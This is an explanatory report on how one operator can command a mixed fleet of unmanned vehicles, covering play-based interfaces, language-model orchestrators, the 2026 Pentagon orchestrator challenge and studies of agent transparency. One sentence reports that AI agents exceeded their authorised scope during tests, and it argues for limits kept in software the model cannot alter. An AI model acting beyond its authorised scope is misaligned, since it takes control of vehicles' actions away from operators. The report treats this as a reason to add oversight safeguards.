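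In *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007) proposed something similar for the US Army. The operator picks a mission template, such as surveillance or finding and destroying roadside bombs, fills in the required details and leaves the rest to the automation. In their planned test, which was close to the convoy example, one person would use two ground vehicles and a surveillance helicopter to make an urban area safe for a convoy, despite obstacles, lost communications and mechanical failures. The proposal included no results and listed higher or unbalanced workload and slow switching between tasks as possible drawbacks. The swarm tactics in OFFSET, a later programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, are also ready-made group tasks.

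### Standing policy

An operator calls a play when there is a job to do, whereas a policy is set in advance and applies to situations that nobody has foreseen in detail. Miller describes a policy interface for allocating capacity on a battlefield communications network. A commander lists kinds of request and gives each an importance value. Requests for weather information might get 0.2 in general, but 0.8 when they come from a reconnaissance task and concern a particular satellite and division. The software checks each new request against the list from the top and uses the first line that matches. That line's value helps decide which requests get capacity first.

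Specific lines have to come before general ones in the list, because only the first line that matches a request applies. Suppose the radio link at the base can carry only three of the six vehicles' video feeds. The operator gives 0.9 to video of the convoy's surroundings, 0.6 to video of the perimeter and 0.2 to any other video. If the 0.2 line is written to cover all video and comes first, it will match every request, and the other two lines will never apply.

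In Miller's system, a superior's value could also act as a ceiling or a floor for a subordinate's value, or the software could combine the two. If the operator gives perimeter video 0.9 but the base commander has set a ceiling of 0.5, the agent uses 0.5. An operator who cannot see the ceiling may think the agent is ignoring the policy.

A policy saves the operator from repeating the same preference with every order, but it does not specify the agent's next action. It also takes effect without a new decision by the operator, so a badly chosen value can go unnoticed until it causes a problem. Miller expected that more specific orders would usually produce results closer to what a commander wants, and he favored reserving policies mainly for unexpected and unfamiliar situations. He had not yet built a system that combined policies with more specific orders. At the base, the operator could set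 a policy for perimeter coverage and video before the mission and call plays during it.

### The RoboFlag experiments

Miller admitted that he had not yet been able to test his prototypes rigorously with users, and that a poorly trained subordinate can cause more work than it saves. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) provided initial evidence from three experiments. Participants played RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag, with up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the experiment, they could steer the robots from waypoint to waypoint, call plays, or both.

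In the first experiment, the delegation interface raised the mission success rate and shortened missions when participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, participants did best when they could use both plays and waypoints, although their workload rose slightly. This makes sense in a game with an opponent, because a play saves time when it suits the situation, and waypoints let the player correct it when the opponent does something unexpected. Workload may have risen because participants had to choose between the two.

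The third experiment compared eight interfaces. Furukawa, who took part in the research, describes how they differed in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*. The plays made robots circle in defence, circle in attack or patrol the border. A superplay, such as "offence" or "defence", combined several plays for more than one robot.

| Robots that one command could cover | Interfaces tested |
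|---|---|
| One | Waypoints only; plays only |
| All | Waypoints only; superplays only |
| Any number the player chose | Waypoints only; plays only; superplays only; all three kinds |

When controlling four robots, participants performed better with the flexible interfaces, which let them choose how many robots a command covered. That advantage disappeared with eight robots. Participants also reported significantly higher workload with eight robots than with four, and higher workload when they had only waypoints than when they had plays.

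Commands for groups matter most when robots have to act together. *Mixed-initiative multirobot control in USAR*, a study of robots for urban search and rescue, explains that attending to robots one at a time works poorly for joint tasks because the operator has to predict several activities at once and can easily get their timing wrong. A group play leaves the timing to the software.

Furukawa suggested that with eight robots the extra work of managing so many choices cancelled out the benefit of flexibility. He tested this with a computer model that simulated an operator recognising the state of the game, making a decision and carrying it out. He ran the model a thousand times for each interface with four and with eight robots. The most flexible interface produced high workload, especially with eight robots, and the pattern of workload broadly matched the participants' ratings.

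The model is weak evidence for his explanation because he built much of that explanation into its assumptions. He assumed that more options would lengthen decisions and that eight robots would need manual help twice as often as four in most conditions. For a player steering a chosen group by waypoints, for example, he set the chance of intervention at 0.2 with four robots and 0.4 with eight. The model first underestimated workload for the interfaces used to command all robots together, and he improved the match by raising the chances of intervention he assumed for them. The match shows that his explanation is possible, but another could fit the same results.

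The base has six vehicles, which falls between the two team sizes in the third experiment. The results support giving its operator both plays and direct control, but not showing every option all the time. A sensible compromise would be to show a few plays by default and the waypoint controls on request.

### IMPACT, a station for base defence

The US Air Force Research Laboratory led a larger effort to use plays. In *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) describe IMPACT, a prototype control station at which one operator manages a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base, including aircraft, ground vehicles and boats.

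To call a play, the operator chooses its type and location, for example air surveillance of a particular building. According to Frost, Ruff and Behymer (2022) in *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, an agent then recommends a vehicle based on factors such as travel time and fuel. A separate algorithm calculates a route that avoids no-fly zones. Once the play is running, monitoring software checks its progress and alerts the operator if, say, the vehicle will arrive late.

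Before confirming, the operator can choose another vehicle, select a sensor or add a condition that the software may have no data on, such as poor visibility. The map shows proposed routes as dashed lines and active routes as solid lines. The operator can also build a play almost from scratch or steer a vehicle by hand. In the later version, operators could start from a vehicle or place on the map, which opened a menu showing only the relevant plays. They could also start from a task manager, which listed the jobs to be done.

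The laboratory tried an early version on seven volunteers from an Air Force base, some experienced with unmanned aircraft and others with base defence. They had 20 minutes of events to respond to, using 13 plays for three aircraft, two ground vehicles and a boat. Six finished. This first experiment served mainly to find faults in the design.

The second experiment used 12 vehicles, four each of air, ground and sea, and 25 plays. It compared IMPACT with a baseline station that had no play-based interfaces and was meant to represent the current state of the art. Eight people with military experience trained for a full day, then on a second day ran four one-hour missions of differing complexity, two with each station. They performed better with IMPACT on several measures, needed significantly fewer mouse clicks to execute plays and rated it more usable.

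The better mission performance is more important than the reduction in clicks, which is almost inevitable when one command replaces several. But the experiment compared two whole stations, and IMPACT offered aids besides plays, such as answering spoken questions, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the plays. It also tested only eight people. The operators did not have to interpret the vehicles' video, because a colleague of the experimenters acted as a separate sensor operator and reported what the cameras showed. An operator who had to do both jobs, like the one at the example base, would have less attention for calling plays.

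The participants could give orders by mouse, touch or voice. In the second experiment they called 388 plays, all but three by mouse. Speech recognition was poor, with an overall word error rate of 34 percent. Two participants called plays by voice but did not confirm them straight away, and those calls took an average of about 14 minutes to complete. At the base, an operator who made the same mistake might believe an aircraft was on its way to the truck while the agent was still waiting for confirmation. But participants used speech for most of their questions to the system, such as which vehicle could reach a place fastest.

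### How plays fail

Sometimes no play fits. Suppose the operator wants one aircraft to keep watching the parked truck while a ground vehicle takes a side track to see behind it. The playbook has "inspect a point", which sends one vehicle, and "search a road", which sends several but does not keep any of them in place. The operator could call two smaller plays, steer one of the vehicles by hand, or use the closest existing play. Playbook researchers call a situation with no play, or only a poorly fitting one, a "non-optimal play environment". They worry that operators will become complacent and lose the skills they need when plays don't help.

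Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, warn that people who get recommendations from software may stop thinking of alternatives. They cite a simulated battle in which software helped people decide which friendly unit should engage which enemy. When the software's recommendation was wrong, people's decisions became much less accurate, whether it gave one choice, three choices or a ranked list of all the choices. This did not happen when the software only supplied information about the possible pairings. The experiment did not involve plays, but a menu of plays could have a similar effect. An operator at the base might order a second inspection from the air because it is on the menu, without considering the side track. Training should therefore include missions in which the best answer is not on the menu.

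Two plays can also need the same vehicle. The perimeter watch uses two aircraft, and when the operator calls "inspect a point" for the truck, the nearest aircraft may be one of those two. If the operator specified two aircraft for the perimeter, the agent has to use another vehicle or report that it cannot satisfy both orders. If two was only the play's default, the agent has more freedom, although the operator may be counting on both. A policy that gives the perimeter priority would settle the conflict without asking the operator. But if the truck has priority, the perimeter watch could be reduced without the operator noticing. Before the operator confirms the second play, the screen should show what the first would lose.

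Some conflicts appear only after the tasks have started. The road search and the perimeter watch may start with different aircraft but both need the same spare an hour later, when batteries run low. Checking which vehicles are free now will not reveal the conflict. Miller's prototype had a timeline of each aircraft's planned activities, which would make such a conflict easier to spot.

The operator may also not know what a play assumes. Miller uses the term "backplane" for the unstated rules and priorities behind an order. People share many of these through training and ordinary life, but software has only those its designers built in. Plays added to an existing control system also inherit its default behaviour, such as returning an aircraft to a set point when it loses its radio link or issuing an alert at a certain fuel level. At the base, the operator might order an aircraft to stay over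 the truck until the convoy has passed, while the control system brings it home when the battery reaches 20 percent. Both instructions are reasonable, but together they could leave the truck unwatched when the convoy arrives.

Miller recommends that the software warn the operator before starting a play that will take an aircraft down to its fuel limit. He accepts that delegation will still produce surprises in any moderately complex system, because explicit orders interact with unstated assumptions. Showing the operator every assumption would not solve this, because, as Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency*, automation cannot reduce people's mental workload if they have to follow everything it does and why.

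The order can help determine what to show the operator. In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller gives the example of an anaesthetist supervising several subordinates. The anaesthetist reviews their initial plans, then hears periodic updates and is interrupted only for significant departures from what was expected. The operator needs to know at the start that the aircraft over the truck will leave when its battery reaches 20 percent, and roughly when that will be. The agent should then interrupt if a stronger wind means the aircraft will have to leave before the convoy has passed.

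## Giving orders in plain language to an AI orchestrator

An operator can use a play only if somebody has already written it, but can give an orchestrator orders in their own words. The Pentagon opened a competition for such software in January 2026. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) quotes one of the competition's sponsors, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who wanted people to command machines as they already command each other, by stating effects, constraints, timing and priorities instead of "clicking through menus or programming behaviors".

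Those four things are close to Miller's goals, constraints and policies, so the content of an order stays much the same. But by choosing each entry in a menu, the operator puts the order into a form that planning software can use, whereas with an orchestrator a language model usually does this, and the operator may not see the result.

### One spoken order, step by step

Suppose a perimeter aircraft, call sign Air Two, has just taken off with a full battery. The operator says: "Air Two, look at the truck by the north culvert. Don't cross the village. Stay fifteen minutes and come back." The truck is 9 kilometres away. Orchestrators differ in detail, but a typical one would handle the order in eight steps: convert the speech to text, interpret it, match the words to places and vehicles, make a plan, check that the plan is valid, get approval, assign tasks to each vehicle, and report back.

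Speech recognition can garble an order before it reaches the language model. Near a running engine, it can turn "fifteen" into "fifty" or drop the word "don't", which reverses the instruction. In the IMPACT experiment, it got about one word in three wrong. Speech recognition has improved since then, but Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* still describes voice control as probably the hardest part of the Pentagon's project. Troops want voice control anyway because it leaves their hands free and lets them watch their surroundings. Ordinary software can compare the words with a short list of call signs and place names, and request a repeat when two candidates are about equally likely. It can also read numbers back digit by digit, since "one five" and "five zero" are hard to confuse.

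A language model then interprets the text by filling in a form, with one field for each thing that the planner needs to know:

| Field | Operator's words | Entry in the form |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "look at" | Inspect a point |
| Place | "the truck by the north culvert" | Object 14 on the map |
| Vehicle | "Air Two" | Aircraft 2 |
| Limit | "Don't cross the village" | Keep out of the village zone |
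| Duration | "Stay fifteen minutes" | Circle for 15 minutes |
| Afterwards | "come back" | Return to the perimeter |

The last entry is a guess, because "come back" could also mean landing at the base. Language models tend to fill such gaps with something plausible, and the completed form doesn't show which entries are guesses. A simple program can check that every required field has an entry of the right type. This catches a missing duration but not a wrong one, and it would accept "cross the village" in place of "keep out of the village". A stricter program could require a supporting quotation from the order for every entry, and prompt the operator to clarify wherever the words allow two readings.

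The software can also make mistakes when matching the operator's words to places and vehicles. An order may refer to "the truck" when the map shows two, or the truck may have left since an aircraft last filmed it. If the model writes the coordinates itself, it can produce a plausible position that is actually in an empty field. A safer design lets it choose only from objects already in the base's database, each with a number, a position and the time of the last sighting. If the search returns two trucks, none, or one not seen for forty minutes, the software should stop and ask the operator. This will not help if the database has the truck in the wrong place.

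Next, the planner routes the aircraft around the village, which adds 1.2 kilometres each way. At 1.2 kilometres a minute, the aircraft needs 8.5 minutes to reach the truck and 8.5 to return. With 15 minutes over the truck, the flight takes 32 minutes. The planner might still choose a route just outside the village boundary, which follows the order as worded but exposes the aircraft to anyone shooting from the houses. A minimum distance from the village, set before the mission, would prevent that.

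The validity check compares the plan with fixed limits. The battery allows 35 minutes of flight after the reserve, so the plan passes. If "fifteen" had become "fifty", the flight would take 67 minutes and the check would reject it. If it had become "five", the flight would take 22 minutes and pass, although the operator would get only a third of the video requested. Checks of this kind catch impossible or forbidden orders but miss errors that produce a different, feasible order.

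The same check should show that only one aircraft will be left on the perimeter. The operator then approves, changes or rejects the plan, and may make a mistake in doing so. After approval, the orchestrator has to issue tasks to more than one vehicle, because the remaining perimeter aircraft needs a longer route to cover the gap.

Vehicles from different makers use different command formats. If Air Two's interface measures time in seconds and the orchestrator sends 15 instead of 900, the aircraft will leave the truck after 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes. A format check will not catch this mistake because the command is formatted correctly. Running the commands in a simulator and comparing the simulated flight with the approved plan would reveal it. Each vehicle should also send back the command it received, so that software can detect any change made in transmission.

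Reports can also mislead. "Truck inspected, nothing found" might mean that the camera had a clear view and recorded nothing unusual, or that the aircraft circled in dust for fifteen minutes. A program can take facts such as how long the truck was in view and when the last image arrived directly from the vehicle's records instead of from a model's summary.

All these checks take time, and an operator who has to answer four questions about one order might have been quicker with a menu. The orchestrator therefore needs to save its questions for cases where the possible readings lead to different actions, such as whether Air Two returns to the perimeter or lands. Whether "look at" means film or photograph matters too little to ask about.

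### Scout AI's Fury

Scout AI, a US defence company, demonstrated an orchestrator called Fury in early 2026. WIRED described a structure much like a chain of command. A model with over 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) interprets the order and assigns tasks to models on the vehicles, which have about 10 billion parameters each. Those models direct lower-level controllers that move the vehicles. Of the three control loops, the controllers handle most of the inner loop, while the large and small language models share the mission.

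A smaller model on each vehicle needs less computing power and can keep working when the radio link to the large model fails. But a second language model then interprets the order. If the large model sends "inspect the truck from the north", the model on the aircraft still has to work out how far north and at what height.

Scout AI also claims that Fury reads each vehicle's documentation and generates instructions in the vehicle's own format, without changes to the flight controller or other onboard software. That would make it quicker to add a vehicle from a new maker. But whether Air Two receives 15 or 900 would then depend on how a model reads the manual, which would make the simulator check more important.

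Scout AI also says that Fury can run mixed fleets when communications are poor, and that it redirects the other vehicles when one aircraft finds what it is looking for. The company describes the operator as "in the loop for supervision", but if the vehicles change tasks without waiting for approval, the operator is on the loop in the sense used here. A successful demonstration shows that the chain can work, but measuring how often it works would take many repeated orders, including badly worded ones.

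### How errors build up between layers

A simple calculation shows why the error rate of each layer matters. Suppose that an order passes through three layers, each layer passes it on correctly 97 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that it arrives intact is:

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.913

If about 91 percent of orders arrived intact, an operator who gave ten orders would have about a 40 percent chance that all ten arrived intact. These rates are invented, not measured on Fury or any other orchestrator.

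Independence is doubtful, because some orders are harder than others for every layer. An order given in a hurry may leave the place vague, and that vagueness can trouble both the large model and the smaller one. Models trained on similar data may also misread a phrase in the same way. Suppose that nine orders in ten are routine and the tenth is difficult:

| Orders | Share of all orders | Each layer correct | Arrive intact |
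|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 99% | 97.0% |
| Difficult | 10% | 79% | 49.3% |
| All | 100% | 97% | 92.3% |

The average for each layer is still 97 percent, and the overall result is slightly better than it would be if errors were independent. But about half the difficult orders fail. An operator is likely to give more of these orders during an attack or after losing a vehicle, when there is the least time to correct a mistake. Testers should therefore report results for unclear and hurried orders separately.

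A model on an aircraft may also correct an earlier layer's mistake by reporting that there is no truck at the position it received. Or it may hide the mistake by inspecting a different truck nearby.

If software checks between layers catch and correct two of every three errors at each layer, each layer's accuracy rises from 97 to 99 percent, and about 97 percent of orders arrive intact. A second language model can do some of this checking, but it may misread an order the same way the first one did. A battery calculation or a database search is less likely to fail for the same reason, which is a good reason to use ordinary software wherever the check can be written as a rule.

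### The Pentagon's orchestrator challenge

The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge on 13 January 2026. It and its partners, the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office for autonomous weapons and vehicles, offered up to $100 million, probably divided among several companies. Companies had until 25 January to apply. The competition runs in sprints of increasing difficulty, and a company that fails one cannot enter the next. The Defense Innovation Unit promised follow-on contracts to companies that perform well.

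Under the guidance reported by Breaking Defense, companies were to provide software that any service member could use without special training. One sample order was "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", a formation in which each vehicle is behind and to the left of the one in front. Another was to hold position, save battery and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The orchestrator also had to work with intermittent communications and accurately show the operator which vehicles it could reach. Companies had to be ready to start testing within ten days of selection.

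The Pentagon had run events with groups of robots for more than a decade, but with simpler aims. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*, the Navy's SWARM used about a dozen autonomous boats in very simple manoeuvres, and its LOCUST programme relied on choreographed ones. The new challenge calls for vehicles from different makers, each able to make some of its own decisions, to follow one person's orders. Companies could build on some existing work. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes Anduril's Lattice, which already lets operators give autonomous systems high-level tasks, though it was not explicitly a plain-language system. The article also mentions studies of a supervisory agent that assigns roles to a team of underwater vehicles under one operator's guidance.

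The Pentagon did not initially name the companies it selected. Most of what is known about them comes from Bloomberg, which relied on documents and anonymous sources. The most detailed bid came from the defence contractor Applied Intuition. According to *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), a *Los Angeles Times* reprint of one of the Bloomberg reports, Applied Intuition would supply the interface and some digital commands, Sierra Nevada Corporation would integrate the parts, and Noda AI would provide the orchestration software that controls the drones. An OpenAI model would help with the orders.

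NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, another reprint, adds SpaceX and xAI to the list, and UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest* adds Palantir.

| Company | Reported role in the bid | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Intuition, with Sierra Nevada Corporation and Noda AI | Interface, integration and control software, with an OpenAI model for orders | Selected |
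| SpaceX and xAI | The whole project | Selected |
| Palantir | Not reported | Selected |
| Google | Not reported | Selected, then withdrew |
| Anthropic | Translating orders and coordinating the fleet | Not selected |

Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that Google left the contest on 11 February. Google officially blamed a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg also mentioned an internal ethics review, so the withdrawal is not evidence of how well its software worked.

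In mid-2026, while the challenge was under way, a new Pentagon office for unmanned systems took over supervision of the organisations behind it, the Defense Innovation Unit and DAWG. Army Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that on 30 September the Pentagon announced a separate command for autonomous warfare. An interim effort, Project Agincourt, is meant to prepare for it.

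On 19 November the Pentagon announced that the orchestrator programme had moved forward. Max Strasiser, the Navy SEAL who is chief operating officer of Project Agincourt, said the work would reduce operators' workload and let them respond faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, evaluators tested the entries live and considered workload and the range of vehicles each entry could integrate. These criteria are sensible, but neither that account nor Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) gives a workload score, an error rate, a number of vehicles or the name of a winner. The Pentagon said it would publish the results when the challenge ended. Companies had expected the challenge to take six months, but it was apparently still going after ten.

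NODA AI (2026) said in August that the Pentagon had given it a $100 million contract to extend its orchestration software across the armed forces. The amount equals the challenge's maximum prize fund, but this does not show the contract came from the challenge. A contract is better evidence of the Pentagon's confidence in a product than of the product's performance, and the claim that one person can direct a mixed fleet in this way still lacks published test results.

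### Should the model translate or direct?

The bids differ over how much of the chain a language model should run. A model that only translates fills in the form, and other software makes the plan and commands the vehicles. The model can also be given the job of directing, in which case it decides which vehicle does what and may change those decisions as events develop.

Two people told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would turn spoken commands into digital instructions and would not be used to operate the drones, integrate weapons or decide on targets. An OpenAI spokesperson called the company's involvement cursory and said that two partners had chosen to build its open-source model into their bids.

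A diagram in the Applied Intuition bid makes the boundary less clear, because it places OpenAI's software in a box labelled "Orchestrator", between the operator and the machines, and assigns it "command-and-control" for a component called Mission Control. That phrase may be only a loose label for translation, since Noda AI supplied the software that controls the drones. Still, contractors can run an open-source model themselves and connect its output to whatever they choose. OpenAI said it would ensure any use complied with its policies, but the practical limit on the model's role would depend on how the contractors built the rest of the system.

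Anthropic proposed a larger role for its model, Claude. A person familiar with the bid said that Claude would translate the commander's intent and coordinate the fleet, but would not take part in targeting or weapons decisions. Humans could monitor and stop the system. According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, which compares their role with OpenAI's, SpaceX and xAI were working on the entire project, but that does not establish how much of the direction they would leave to a language model.

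Some defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should be limited to translation and should not control how drones behave. Several people familiar with the challenge were concerned about letting it turn speech into operational decisions without a human in the loop. Language models can also produce false answers that look reliable. If a model only translates the operator's order into a form, its mistakes will be in that form, where the operator and ordinary software can check for them. A conventional planner is also easier to test, because engineers can make it return the same plan from the same data.

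The argument for letting a language model direct the vehicles, rather than only translate the operator's orders, is that a correct translation can quickly become outdated. If fog closes in while the link to the operator is down, the software has to decide whether to continue the search. A conventional planner can handle fog if its designers included visibility in its data. A language model may be able to use information the designers left out, such as an operator's remark that the far end of the road floods after rain. But if the model makes an odd change of route because of that remark while the link is down, nobody can check its reasoning until the aircraft is back in contact.

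In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their general-purpose agents had exceeded their authorised scope during tests. Limits on what a vehicle may do should therefore sit in separate software that the model cannot change.

A model restricted to translation still makes some judgements. The Pentagon's sample order for unmanned boats, "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", leaves little to interpret once the orchestrator has a list of the boats in the pods. The order about Line Bravo, however, requires somebody to decide what counts as a threat. If the model fills in "any vehicle", a farm truck could set the boats or aircraft moving two hours later. The model's wording would then have determined when they moved, even though it had only translated the order. For such terms, the form should offer definitions that a commander has already approved, and leave the field empty if the operator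 has not chosen one.

### What planning experiments have found

Most published experiments on language models that plan for several robots use simulated households. They test some of the skills a military orchestrator needs, such as dividing a job between machines with different abilities and putting the steps in the right order, but they don't include jamming, fuel limits or an enemy.

*PARTNR* (2025), by Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, is a set of 100,000 household tasks, described in plain language, for a person and a robot to do together. The models tested coordinated poorly, lost track of which tasks were finished and had trouble recovering from errors. When a model worked with a real person, the pair needed 1.5 times as many steps as two people working together and 1.1 times as many as one person working alone.

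That is a warning for the base, where an orchestrator is worth having only if giving and correcting orders takes the operator less effort than the orchestrator saves. Newer models are much more capable and would probably do better. But the comparison with a person working alone is still useful. The Pentagon's evaluators could make a similar one by giving the same missions to operators with an orchestrator and to operators with a good menu of plays.

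Chang and colleagues also found that a small model, after extra training on planning data, could match a model nine times its size and produce answers 8.6 times faster. This supports putting smaller models on vehicles, at least for tasks that resemble their training, but it does not show that they would handle other orders equally well.

*LaMMA-P* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between a language model and a conventional search program. The language model breaks down the instruction and states the problem in a formal language, and the search program then finds the sequence of actions. On simulated household tasks for teams of different robots, the system's success rate was 105 percent higher than that of existing planners based on language models. This is a relative increase, so if an existing planner completed 40 of 100 tasks, LaMMA-P would complete 82. It also used the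 robots' time and actions more efficiently.

The result supports combining a language model with conventional planning, but the comparison was between whole systems, so it does not show that the search program caused all of the improvement. The search program also cannot correct errors in how the model formulates the problem. If the model misidentifies which truck the operator means by "the truck", the search program will plan an efficient route to the wrong one.

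For the base, the evidence best supports having the language model fill in the form and a conventional planner assign the six vehicles. The model could still suggest a different plan when the operator mentions something the planner has no data on, such as the flooded road. That plan should pass the same battery, zone and perimeter checks as any other before the operator sees it.

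## Checking the agent's plan before approving it

When the agent needs approval, the operator can stop a bad plan only by recognising that it is bad. The operator has to check that the agent understood the order, that the vehicles can carry out the plan, and that the plan stays within the limits. The operator also has to work out what the plan will take away from other tasks.

Suppose the operator says, "Have an aircraft look at the truck by the north culvert for fifteen minutes, and keep it away from the village." This version of the order lets the agent choose the aircraft, and it proposes taking Air Two off the perimeter. The flight would still take 32 minutes, against a limit of 35. Software can check the battery and the village boundary better than the operator can. But if speech recognition has turned "fifteen" into "five", the plan will still pass those checks, and software cannot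 judge whether a closer look at a truck is worth half an hour of thinner cover on the perimeter. The operator should therefore focus mostly on whether the plan matches what they meant and how it affects other tasks. They should still glance at the limits, because they may know that the people shooting at aircraft have moved to a farm outside the village boundary.

### Three levels of transparency

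Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida proposed a model of what the screen should show. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, built it on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, but applied them to the agent. Level 1 shows what the agent is trying to do, level 2 shows why, and level 3 shows what it expects to happen and how sure it is. For the truck, the display might look like this:

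| Level | Display for the proposed flight | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1: goal, status and plan | Air Two passes east of the village, circles the truck by the north culvert for 15 minutes and returns to the perimeter | Whether the agent understood the order |
| 2: reasons and constraints | Air Two has a full battery. The road aircraft have too little left to circle for 15 minutes. Avoiding the village adds 1.2 km each way | Whether the choice makes sense and respects the limits |
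| 3: forecast and uncertainty | Back in 31 to 34 minutes, limit 35. Each point on the perimeter seen every 8 minutes instead of every 4. Truck last seen 6 minutes ago; the plan assumes it has not moved | Whether the plan is likely to work, and what it costs elsewhere |

This operator most needs the line about the perimeter, but it is the easiest to leave out because a forecast for the truck inspection alone would not include it.

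Pictures can replace some of the text. Chen and colleagues report a suggestion to draw the vehicle that will arrive soonest with the largest icon, and to fade the icons of vehicles that lack the right equipment. An operator could then quickly see why the agent did not choose the closest vehicle. Coloured blocks could show how much fuel each plan uses, turning red where a plan would use reserve fuel.

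Probabilities are harder to display well. A rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but the same change looks large when expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues found the research on showing uncertainty inconsistent, but tended to favour ranges and graphics over single numbers. For the flight to the truck, "31 to 34 minutes, limit 35" is more useful than "96 percent chance of success", because the operator can see how little extra headwind would make the plan fail.

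Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only two of the three levels, the proposed action and its likely outcome, and not the reasons. That is plausible, but Bhaskara (2017) pointed out in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, that nobody had tested it.

More transparency should not always produce more trust, because an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable ought to trust it less. The model is meant to help people accept right plans and reject wrong ones. Chen and colleagues also allow for the possibility that the operator sees that a plan is wrong but replaces it with another wrong one.

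### Do people catch more wrong plans?

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the model on a simplified version of the IMPACT station. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through 24 missions. For each mission, the agent offered two plans and recommended plan A. Plan A was right in five of every eight missions. In the other three, outside information such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report made plan B better.

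Every participant did eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest showed only the plan. The next added the reasons, in text and in a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and sensor coverage. The fullest display also showed uncertainty, with see-through wedges and icons and lines such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Bhaskara gives the rates for the two fuller displays, and subtracting the gains in that review gives the top row:

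| Display | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

At these rates, a participant who saw eight missions, three of them with wrong plans, would approve about 1.4 wrong plans with the simplest display and 0.6 with the fullest. Showing the agent's reasons helped participants both accept right plans and reject wrong ones. Showing uncertainty made little difference to how often they accepted right plans but helped them considerably in rejecting wrong ones, probably because they could see which items to check. Workload and response time did not rise when the display gave more information.

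These are good results, but the participants had an easier task than the operator at the base. A participant who correctly rejected plan A had plan B ready, and B was then the right answer. An operator who rejects the flight to the truck may have to come up with another plan. The supporting information in the study was also always accurate. If a language model writes the reasons, they may not match the calculation that produced the plan, so the display should take them from the planner's own data. Finally, the agent was wrong three times in eight, which gave participants more reason to stay alert than a reliable agent would.

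The fullest display showed both forecasts and uncertainty, so this experiment could not show which of them helped. A follow-on experiment by Stowers and colleagues separated the two. According to *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army review by Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), showing uncertainty again improved performance, mostly by helping people reject wrong plans. It did not significantly raise their trust. The display with uncertainty also got the lowest usability scores, although Bhaskara notes that Stowers and colleagues did not report whether that difference was statistically significant.

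Showing uncertainty did not help in every study. Selkowitz and colleagues tested four displays for a small robot accompanying an infantry squad, using the freeze method to measure awareness. Participants scored highest on understanding the robot's reasoning and foreseeing the results when the display included forecasts but not uncertainty. Adding uncertainty did not raise the scores further. This result may differ from the others because participants were following the robot's actions rather than choosing between two plans, and knowing what the agent is unsure about is most useful to someone with a decision to make.

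### When an extra fact makes checking worse

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a later RoboLeader study, found that one additional fact could undo the benefit of giving reasons. Participants again did the convoy task. At each possible hazard, the agent proposed a different route, which they could accept or reject. The proposals were right 66 percent of the time. Messages from the commander showed whether a hazard was real or had already cleared, so a careful participant could catch the wrong proposals.

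In the first experiment, each of 60 people completed three missions and received one kind of message throughout. One group's messages only recommended a change of route. The second group's messages also gave the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The third group's messages included both the reason and when it was reported, such as one hour ago.

People who saw the reason for a recommendation accepted significantly fewer wrong proposals than those who saw only the recommendation. People who also saw the age of the report accepted more wrong proposals than those who saw the reason alone, and did not do significantly better than those who saw only the recommendation. The three groups did not differ in how often they rejected right proposals or how long they took to decide.

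The age of a weather report matters because, as Chen and colleagues warned in the 2014 report, an old one could make a plan outdated. But a participant who is told that a report of fog is one hour old can't judge whether the fog is still there without knowing how long fog usually lasts. For participants who don't know, the report's age adds a doubt they can't resolve. Wright and colleagues concluded that this ambiguity encouraged people to go along with the agent.

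A better display would show the operator how the age of the information affects its reliability. The 2014 report describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues that used green, yellow and red to show how reliable each piece of information was, taking its age into account. Under heavy demands, performance dropped less for people who had these colours than for people who used the decision aid without them. At the base, the operator could quickly read a yellow mark beside the truck's position, and open it to see that the last sighting was six minutes ago.

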